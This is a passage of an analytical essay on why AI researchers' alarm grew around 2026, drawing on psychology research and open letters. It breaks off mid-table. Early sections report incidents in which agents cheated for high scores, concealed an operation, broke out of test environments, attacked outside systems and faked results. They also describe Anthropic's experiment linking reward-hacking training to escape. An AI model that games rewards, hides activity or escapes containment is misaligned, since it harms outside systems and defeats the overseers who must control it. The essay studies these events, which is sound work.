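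From this, Cotra concluded that within six months agents would probably be able to hide a lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. The known cases from half a year earlier had involved single agents cheating on a test, and she said the attack felt more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. No scale exists for measuring that distance, so her comparison is a better indication of how alarmed she was than of how likely a takeover is. Some readers objected that most routes to a takeover would still be closed in six months. Another suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful.

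Redwood described the behaviour much as that reader did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood called it score-seeking misalignment and not part of a longer-term scheme. This is less frightening than a secret plan but hardly reassuring, because developers train models to seek high scores.

To test the connection, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations of that summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before the extra training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Optimists can take this as good news because it identifies a fault that engineers can repair. But Anthropic also reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster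 than it could check them, and that some flawed ones still got through.

The Hugging Face incident was not isolated. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count can't show that misbehaviour is becoming more common, because people use far more agents than before and METR was looking for such cases.

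### The pauses and the effect on researchers

The pauses were narrow. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and kept its largest planned run on hold. Besides the incident, its reasons included early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI also added monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

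Nolan reports in her account of Jacob Coxon's resignation that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Both companies had been alarmed enough to accept delays, but neither gave up building its next model.

Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wrote that next time companies should slow down before "any absurd loss of control events". Samuel Marks of Anthropic cited the break-ins to explain why AI developers fear their own technology, and noted that nobody had asked the models to do this. According to the Financial Times, some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. *AI 'godfather'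 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) cites the report without giving numbers.

Other developments besides the incidents also frightened people that summer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names two more causes of the shift in opinion. One was an Anthropic report on users who had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. The other was the growing number of scientists giving warnings and of people using AI themselves. Because researchers were exposed to all of this at once, Marks's reference to the break-ins shows that he considered them a good reason for concern, but not that he would have been calm without them.

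### Researchers who stayed calm

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the alarm. He denies both that researchers are near their goal and that reaching it would be dangerous.

Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He said it reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He thinks machines will need a different kind of system, one that understands its physical surroundings and predicts what will happen. His new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing that approach, so his scientific reputation and his money depend on language models having limits.

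He made a separate argument against danger in the same speech, which 박 (2026) reported in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. According to Forlini, he has "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents and blames leaky, badly designed test environments. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do.

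LeCun and Cotra largely agree about what happened at Hugging Face but disagree about what counts as obedience. If OpenAI asked for a high score, agents that attacked another company to get one were following instructions, and better containment would have solved the problem. But if OpenAI asked for honest solutions, the agents put the score above the request and will keep looking for weaknesses in any new containment. Anthropic's experiment supports the second interpretation, because a change in training altered how models behaved in the same simulated environment.

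LeCun's exception for mathematics and software also matters more than he allows, because AI research consists largely of those two subjects. A system that couldn't understand a kitchen could still speed up the development of its successor. LeCun would then have to rely on his other argument, that progress will stay gradual.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the goal of superintelligence itself, which he calls a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He attributes the alarm to the social world of young people at AI companies, many of whom, he says, have no engineering background and get attention by resigning. That may describe some of them, but it can't explain the fears of Hinton, Bengio, or the chief scientists who signed the July statement.

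Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is persuasive only while the danger is far off, since crowding on Mars would be a reasonable concern once a million people had settled there. In 2025 Ng was still calling AGI overhyped.

He has also questioned the danger more directly. In late 2023 he said he had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to carry out a plan to kill everyone, using pretend tools such as one for starting a nuclear war. This was a fair test of whether the model would obey such an order, but it didn't cover what happened in 2026, when agents misbehaved while pursuing the ordinary goal of a high score.

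Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for calm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Inventing a method is quick compared with building useful products around it, and changing how hospitals, courts and factories operate is slower still. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system gains power only if people connect it to things that matter, and that people can limit those connections with audits, monitoring and restricted access.

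Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on timing than Ng's or LeCun's. Even if a laboratory announced AGI tomorrow, they would expect its effects to be slow, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. They therefore deny that catastrophe is near whenever AGI is.

The 2026 incidents, which came after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, partly support its argument. Ordinary security failures played a large part, and the companies responded with the kinds of control the essay recommends. But the harm reached outside companies before anyone had released the models or built products with them, so slow adoption offered no protection. The essay is therefore more reassuring about dangers that require society to adopt AI widely than about those that can begin inside a company's own computers.

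### How far to trust accounts of a changed mind

People are bad at remembering their own earlier opinions. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' views on busing pupils to integrate schools. They later had a persuasive speaker change the students' minds, then asked the students to recall their original answers. The students tended to remember having held their new opinion all along.

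This error makes people underestimate how much they have changed, so a researcher who reports a reversal probably did change. The size of the change is less certain, because a conversion story is more striking if the researcher had foreseen nothing. Older records can help check these accounts. Hinton recalled in 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away "or even longer", which fits what he told Bostrom in 2015. Robert Wright, a journalist who interviewed Hinton in 1983, asks in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) whether Hinton himself grasped the power of his approach.

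People's accounts of why they changed their minds deserve less trust. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. Bengio may be right that he looked away from the danger to protect his life's work, but he can't observe his own motives any more directly than the shoppers could. He may also have been calm in 2019 simply because AI systems were weak then.

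Researchers' actions can show whether they mean their warnings. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) notes that leading AI developers keep writing that they should perhaps stop, then go back to building more powerful systems. He doesn't conclude that they are lying, since they may believe they have no choice. Bengio's actions match his words more closely, because he gave up his old research programme. Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence, since he was 75 and had other reasons to retire.

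Even a sincere and accurate account describes only one person, and journalists look for people with dramatic stories. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a fairer sample, because the jury chose them for their research, not their views on risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became deeply alarmed, and Yann LeCun did not. All three had worked on neural networks for decades and saw the same systems appear, so understanding the technology was not enough to make LeCun worry. He didn't see ChatGPT as a sign that the goal was close. To become worried, he would have to change his mind about that and also stop believing that engineers can build the controls.

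## How people react as a risky goal comes near

Researchers may change their minds for reasons other than evidence. Psychologists have long studied how people and animals behave as they approach something they both want and fear. Several of their theories predict that fear rises near the goal even without new information about the danger. Research on motivated reasoning suggests instead that people close to success play down its risks.

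A researcher who follows the evidence may also become more worried, because a shorter timeline raises the risk by any given date. A psychological explanation is needed only for a change in worry that the evidence doesn't explain. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and expects news next month that is equally likely to move her estimate to 15 percent or to 5 percent. On average, her estimate next month will still be 10 percent. If she expected the average to be 12 percent, she should raise her estimate to 12 percent now. When many people's worry rises predictably as a date comes near, they are probably responding to something besides evidence.

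### Wanting and fearing the same thing

In the 1940s the American psychologist Neal Miller developed a theory of approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same goal attracts and frightens. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learned to run down an alley for food and then received an electric shock at the food dish. Miller assumed that attraction and fear both grow as the rat gets nearer, but that fear grows faster. Hunger is internal, so the rat feels it everywhere in the alley. Its fear comes mainly from the sight and smell of the place where it was shocked, so the fear fades quickly with distance. At the start of the alley the attraction is stronger, and the rat sets off. Partway along, the fear becomes as strong as the attraction, and the rat stops or moves back and forth.

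Judson Brown measured the two forces in 1948. He put rats in harnesses, stopped them briefly in the alley and recorded how hard they pulled. Hungry rats that had learned to run to food at the end of the alley pulled towards it with a force of 56.5 grams when they were 30 centimetres from the end and 40.9 grams at 170 centimetres. Other rats, which had received strong shocks at the end, pulled away from it with 198.4 grams at 30 centimetres and only 2.1 grams at 170 centimetres.

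A straight line through each pair of measurements gives the pull in grams at any distance d, in centimetres:

attraction = 56.5 − 0.111 × (d − 30)

avoidance = 198.4 − 1.402 × (d − 30)

| Distance from the end | Attraction | Avoidance | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 40.9 g | 2.1 g | 38.8 g forward |
| 140 cm | 44.2 g | 44.2 g | none |
| 100 cm | 48.7 g | 100.3 g | 51.6 g back |
| 30 cm | 56.5 g | 198.4 g | 141.9 g back |

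The lines cross 140 centimetres from the end, so a rat with both kinds of training should stop there. This is a prediction, because each of Brown's rats had only one kind. Straight lines are also a simplification. In *Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, 16 rats ran down a 20-foot runway for sugar water, and the line describing their speed was partly curved. But curved lines would cross too, as long as avoidance starts weaker than attraction and ends up stronger.

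The theory also implies that wanting a goal more can make an animal more afraid. If the rat is much hungrier and pulls 50 grams harder towards the food at every distance, the lines cross at about 101 centimetres, where avoidance is 99 grams instead of 44. The hungrier rat gets closer and is more than twice as frightened when it stops. In AI, money and competition could work like hunger, drawing researchers nearer to a goal they fear without making it safer. They would then be more frightened than they would have been without those pressures, which fits people who warn about AI and keep building it.

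Seymour Epstein and Walter Fenz looked for similar patterns in people. In a study published in 1965, they had sport parachutists rate their fear at points from the night before a jump until after the landing. Novices' fear climbed until the signal to get ready, shortly before the jump, and then fell. Experienced jumpers were most afraid on the morning of the jump and grew calmer as it approached. Epstein and Fenz thought experience had taught these jumpers to control their fear, and to do it earlier. But frightened people tend to give up parachuting, so the experienced group may have been calmer from the start.

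By analogy, researchers who have released many AI models should feel most afraid early in a project and fairly calm by the launch. Nobody has released a superintelligence, so the novices' pattern, in which fear rises until the last chance to stop, may be a better guide to how researchers would feel before releasing one.

A parachutist learns almost nothing about her parachute between breakfast and the aircraft door, so changes in her fear must come mostly from the approaching jump. An AI researcher learns a great deal as her goal gets closer, so her growing worry could be a rational response to evidence. Miller's theory and the rational explanation predict different reactions if the goal moves away. Suppose an unexpected obstacle delays superintelligence until 2045. A researcher who follows the evidence would lower her estimate of the risk by 2030, but she would lower her estimate of the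 risk if superintelligence is built only as far as the delay allows more preparation. If Miller's theory applies to her, she should also feel much keener on building the system.

The companies' pauses and restarts in the summer of 2026 look a little like the rat's hesitation. But OpenAI added monitoring during that period, and people calmly weighing the evidence might have done the same. The comparison also fails because the food stays where it is when the rat stops, while a researcher's competitors can bring the goal closer even if she stops. She may therefore never find a distance at which her desire for the goal and her fear of it balance.

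### Distance and detail

According to construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the 1990s, people think about distant events in terms of their purpose and about near ones in terms of practical detail. Psychologists often test this with a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of an action. Locking a door, for example, can be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". If the theory is right, people who imagine locking the door next year will choose the purpose more often than people who imagine doing it tomorrow.

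Liberman, Eyal and colleagues (2004), in *The pros and cons of temporally near and distant action*, extended the idea to arguments for and against an action. Their participants considered the arguments against an action only if those for it were strong enough, but considered the arguments for it regardless of how strong those against it were. The researchers concluded that people think about arguments in favour at a more abstract level, so these should dominate while an action is far off, and objections should gain weight as it comes near. In further experiments, people thought of more arguments for exam procedures, public policies and personal choices, and fewer against them, when these were set in the more distant future.

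For AI researchers, this would mean thinking about cures for diseases when AGI is distant, and about who can switch it off when it is due next year. They would probably also lose some confidence in their theories as AGI gets closer. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006), in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, found that people trusted theory-based predictions about psychological experiments more when the experiments were further in the future. A researcher might likewise find a general plan for controlling AI less convincing as the time to try it approaches.

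However, large replications have badly weakened the theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 78 laboratories that tested 11,775 people, including 2,941 in a repeat of Liberman and Trope's original experiment on time. The difference between groups was 0.92 standard deviations in the original, which is large, and 0.08 in the repeat. In the repeat, people who imagined acting next year chose the abstract description for an average of 9.41 of 19 actions, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined acting tomorrow. A separate check found that participants had noticed the difference in time, so inattention can't easily explain the result.

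*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with larger samples, 6,513 people in total, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate.

Supporters of the theory dispute the multi-laboratory result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that many participants were inattentive, that some were not tested in their native language, and that some translations changed the meaning of the questions. It also reanalyses part of the data and reports a new study, and both show an effect of time. The effect may be real under good conditions, but careful experimenters struggle to detect it, so a profession's growing alarm must have a stronger cause.

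These results weaken the proposed explanation for the 2004 finding. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a tiny effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on judgement and behaviour that earlier studies reported. The results don't directly refute the finding itself, because the team measured how abstractly people think, not how they weigh arguments.

Objections can also multiply because engineers can't list the faults of a machine that nobody has designed. To separate this from the effect of time, a psychologist could give researchers the same description of a finished AI system and the same safety results, and vary only the release date. If the researchers given the earlier date listed more objections, a difference in evidence could not be the reason. The psychologist could also ask people about something harmless, such as moving to a new office, since construal-level theory implies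 that objections to the move should gain weight as it approaches too.

The public policy experiment resembles the case of AI more closely than the exam experiments do, because a policy affects many people. But its participants had not spent years working on the policy's details. A researcher who works on AI systems every day may think about AGI concretely even if she expects it in thirty years. If so, working closely on AI could have the effect that the theory attributes to nearness in time.

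### Expecting bad news

Students often become more pessimistic about their results just before they get them. In 1996 James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez published a study in which students predicted an exam score on four occasions. A month before the exam, their predictions were too high. They were more realistic after taking it, but moments before the professor handed back their papers, they predicted scores that were too low. In 1993 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had also found that people's confidence fell as a test or laboratory task drew near.

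Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd (2006), in *Forsaking Optimism*, review this research and offer two main explanations. People may be learning, or they may be bracing, which means lowering their expectations so that bad news hurts less. Learning probably explains much of another result from 1996. Final-year students who were looking for work became more pessimistic about their starting salaries as graduation approached, while classmates who were not looking stayed optimistic (University of Florida, *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst*, 1996). The job hunters had presumably found out what employers were offering, unlike the students waiting for a professor to call their names, who had received no new information.

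The review also describes an experiment on an invented medical condition. Shepperd and a colleague told students that 20 percent of them would test positive. Only those who expected to take the test put their own chance above 20 percent, and their estimates rose over time. The effect disappeared when the condition was harmless. In other experiments, students who were short of money were more likely than their classmates to expect a $78 bill, and people were less pessimistic about an illness if they thought medication could control it.

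Such pessimism may come partly from people feeling their hearts race before they perform and taking this as a sign that they will do badly. Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998), in *What, Me Worry?*, led some participants to blame their nervousness on "subliminal noise". These people were more confident than participants without this explanation, although they knew no more about the task. Imagination can also lower confidence long before the event. In *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence*, a month before an exam, students who had to imagine better outcomes felt no more confident than other students did on exam day.

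Applied to AI, this research predicts that developers' worry should rise in the days before a result such as the end of a training run or the report of a safety test. It should rise most among people who have a lot to lose and little control, and fall if the result is good. A company could check for this by running a test, keeping the result secret for a week and asking staff each day how likely the model is to have failed. Staff would learn nothing new during that week, so a steady rise in their estimates would be bracing for bad news.

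Bracing is a much weaker explanation for a decade of growing worry about catastrophe. It protects people from disappointment, which nobody would be alive to feel after extinction. The theory also suggests that capability researchers should lose confidence in their own success as it comes near, but respondents to the 2023 survey expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 respondents had. Researchers may still brace for a loss of reputation or a failed launch, but in those cases, as with exam results, particular people would get the bad news on a known day.

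### Fear that ignores the odds

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that when people face danger, they judge how likely and how bad an outcome is, and also have an immediate feeling about it, such as dread. The feeling depends heavily on how soon the outcome may come and how vividly they can picture it, but hardly at all on its probability. When the feeling and the judgement conflict, the feeling often determines what people do.

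In some experiments, volunteers wait through a countdown that may end in an electric shock. Their bodies react more strongly if they expect a stronger shock, but the stated chance of getting one makes little difference unless it is zero. In 1971 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect a shock in three, six or twelve minutes, and those with the shortest wait had the fastest heartbeats.

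Loewenstein's team also asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk. They could stay in the taxi or walk five miles. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16, and they thought they were more likely than the average student to get out. Students who saw a bigger difference in worry also tended to see a bigger difference in behaviour. This connects feelings with choices, but the ride was imaginary, and the students' beliefs about their own caution could have shaped both answers.

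On this theory, a researcher could be calm about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in 2060 and terrified by a 5 percent chance of one next year. The theory therefore fits a pattern in which alarm grows while the median risk estimate in surveys stays flat. Shorter timelines also fit that pattern, because they put the same total risk into fewer years.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when a danger shrinks. Suppose a new alignment method cut a researcher's estimate of the risk over the next year from 10 percent to 1 percent. Her worry would fall by about nine-tenths if it followed her estimate, but she would be almost as frightened as before if it depended mainly on how close the date was.

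Fear can also spread to unrelated risks. Loewenstein's team cites an experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from various causes, including floods and disease. The attack on Hugging Face gave researchers good reason to think losing control of AI was more likely, but it had nothing to do with floods. If they had also become more afraid of floods that week, mood would have explained part of the change.

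Personal fear may not govern the decisions people make for others. Loewenstein's team describes a study in which anxious people chose more cautiously than calm people for themselves, but not for another person. A frightened researcher might therefore accept a risk for humanity that she would refuse for herself. Bengio's account of his children and grandchildren suggests that thinking about particular people may restore the feeling.

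### Reasons to play down the danger

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct reasons that seem good enough. In an experiment she published in 1987, students read an article claiming that caffeine could cause a serious disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not at risk, consumption made no such difference.

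A capability researcher's income, friendships and opinion of her life's work may all depend on AI being good for the world. The closer she gets to success, the more she would lose by concluding that AI is dangerous. Motivated reasoning should therefore make her calmer than the evidence warrants.

This can last only as long as a researcher has plausible reasons for it. Each new system makes it harder for her to believe that it is too early to worry, until she has to find another reason or change her mind. The theory can thus explain why someone stays calm for a long time and then suddenly becomes worried, which is how Bengio describes his own experience. But one surprising system can also change a rational person's mind suddenly, so we can't tell why someone changed their mind from how quickly they did it.

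A more informative test would change people's interests while the evidence stayed the same. For example, a laboratory could let a randomly chosen half of its staff sell their shares. If the sellers became more worried than their colleagues over the next month, their financial stake had probably been making them less worried. The choice would need to be random because the most worried employees might otherwise sell first.

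According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and may change the belief to relieve it. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify a lie, while those paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they had told the truth.

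Newer evidence is also less favourable to dissonance theory. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a test by 39 laboratories in which students wrote essays supporting a policy they opposed. Writing the essay shifted their opinions somewhat. According to the theory, the shift should have been larger when students felt free to refuse, but the laboratories found no difference.

Even if the theory holds, AI researchers won't necessarily be calm. An engineer who fears the system she is building could relieve the conflict by deciding it is safe. She could also decide that a more careless company would build it if she left, which would let her keep working while still afraid. That belief may be true even though it is convenient. Like the students paid $20, an engineer who admits she does it for the money has no need to persuade herself of anything.

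Researchers can also have motives to be alarmed. A safety researcher's funding and standing may depend on the danger being real, so she may examine reassuring results more harshly than frightening ones. An experimenter could test for bias by giving capability and safety researchers two equally sound studies of the same model, one reassuring and one alarming, and counting the faults each group finds in each study.

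### When everyone faces the same outcome

Most of these experiments involve one person or one rat facing a private outcome within minutes or weeks. *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* studied a Californian vote on legalising cannabis, which is closer to a shared risk. Researchers surveyed residents five times, starting a month before the vote and ending after it. As the vote neared, well-informed voters tended to think the measure less likely to pass, in line with the polls. Being well informed made less difference among the measure's supporters. Supporters who stayed optimistic were more likely to vote and were more disappointed when the measure failed.

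Evidence seems to have changed these voters' expectations, though hope seems to have held some of them back. There is little sign that bracing for bad news made them more pessimistic. But voters could check their expectations against opinion polls. AI researchers have no poll to check how likely superintelligence is to go badly, so their moods and interests can affect their estimates more.

Carroll and colleagues report that people stay more optimistic when they think they can influence an outcome or its consequences. A single engineer can do little about the pace of AI, so she may be pessimistic about the danger even though the leading companies together could slow it down. By the same reasoning, chief scientists should be calmer than junior staff because they have more influence, but Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that the most senior people are the most concerned. If he is right, something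 else must outweigh any comfort they get from their influence.

The length of the wait matters too. A racing heart before a shock lasts for minutes, while AI researchers live with their worry for years and may get used to it. It is also unclear from these theories how near a goal must be before fear starts to rise. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for HLMI moved closer, to 24 years away, but the median risk estimate did not change. That would count against the theories if 24 years were near, but it may be far enough away that fear is still weak. Brown's shocked rats pulled away with just 2.1 grams of force at 170 centimetres, about one percent of the force he measured at 30 centimetres.

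## Open letters and how private worry becomes public

Counting signatures on open letters can miss worried researchers whose jobs give them reasons to keep quiet. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had not signed that spring's open letters on AI because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job.

Open letters are still the most visible record of alarm in the field. Six stand out, but their requests differed widely.

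| Date | Request | Signatories | From frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | More than 8,000 | A small minority, including DeepMind's three founders |
| March 2023 | An immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 | A few researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic |
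| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | About 350 at launch | Dozens, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| June 2024 | Protection for employees who warn about AI risks | 13 | All, though eight had left the company concerned |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 100,000 | Very few |
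| July 2026 | Government support for developing tools to pace AI | 1,171 on 29 July | All |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the letters of January 2015, March 2023 and October 2025. The 2015 letter said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which almost any engineer could accept. Yann LeCun and Thomas Dietterich both signed it and later rejected the alarm about AI. The letter's many signatures are therefore poor evidence that the people who signed it feared AI.

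The March 2023 letter asked for much more. It called on the laboratories to pause, and on governments to impose a pause if they did not. No leading laboratory paused, and the early list of signatories contained some false signatures, including LeCun's. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence, 22-word statement on extinction. It committed nobody to any action, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed it.

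The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was about the risks employees take when they speak out. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticizing them over AI risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

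Laboratory leaders signed the letters that asked little of them, while the two that demanded a halt were signed mostly by outsiders. A milder request could therefore explain why more insiders signed in 2026 than in 2023. Even so, the employees who signed in July 2026 asked for the means to slow down, which neither the 2015 letter nor the extinction statement had mentioned.

### What the employees asked for in July 2026

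The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time" because the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, progress could then outrun human understanding and control, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

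The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now, as Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day the letter appeared. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Some headlines didn't make this distinction, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

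The list grew from 1,134 names on 28 July to 1,171 the next day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief science officer. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the first evening, using LinkedIn for the number of staff at each company:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
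|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4 percent of the staff at these companies had signed. The share among researchers was probably higher, because the LinkedIn staff count includes salespeople and lawyers. Many people may also not have seen the letter by then. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so this may not confirm Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff are the most concerned.

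The signers' personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must slow the race "to survive". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

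The wording was broad enough for all of them to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would think of AI models hacking companies, while signers would think of machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks this was deliberate, since a blunter text would have lost signatures. Signing is therefore good evidence that someone wants the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

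Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter. Signing probably took more nerve at Meta than at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed.

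### The company heads join in

In September the heads of the companies went further than their employees had. On the 12th, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had been absent from the July letter, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction at 7 p.m.

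Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

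He proposes that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue training throughout. He says American companies should slow by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them.

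ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible international deals by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

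Amodei opposed a pause in 2023, and he says it made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. His position therefore changed both because he is more worried and because he thinks a delay would achieve more. Someone could start calling for a slowdown for the second reason alone, without being any more afraid.

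Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out the limits of his position, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

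### How speech can change while belief does not

People can start to say something because others have said it first, so four rivals agreeing within nine hours may not have suddenly changed their minds.

The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea of preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In his account, a person deciding what to say in public considers the effect on policy, how other people will treat her, and the satisfaction of being honest. One voice seldom changes policy, so she mostly weighs the harm to her reputation against the discomfort of hiding what she thinks. As more people speak up, speaking would harm her reputation less, and at some point she speaks too.

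Kuran's best-known case is Eastern Europe in 1989. A few months later, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Many had disliked the regime for years, but each had seen neighbours who appeared to support it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such cascades in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the model works equally well for an open letter. Suppose a laboratory has 100 employees, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. The employee with threshold 1 sees that name and adds hers, which makes two names, enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

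Now suppose that the employee with threshold 1 gets a stricter manager and wants to see two names before she signs. The first person signs as before, but nobody is willing to be second, and the letter ends with one name. In general, if F(r) is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower, then:

signers in the next round = F(signers in this round)

The cascade stops when the two numbers are equal. In the original laboratory F(1) is 2, so one signature leads to a second. After the change F(1) is 1, so the cascade stops at one signature.

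| Thresholds | Final number of signers | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
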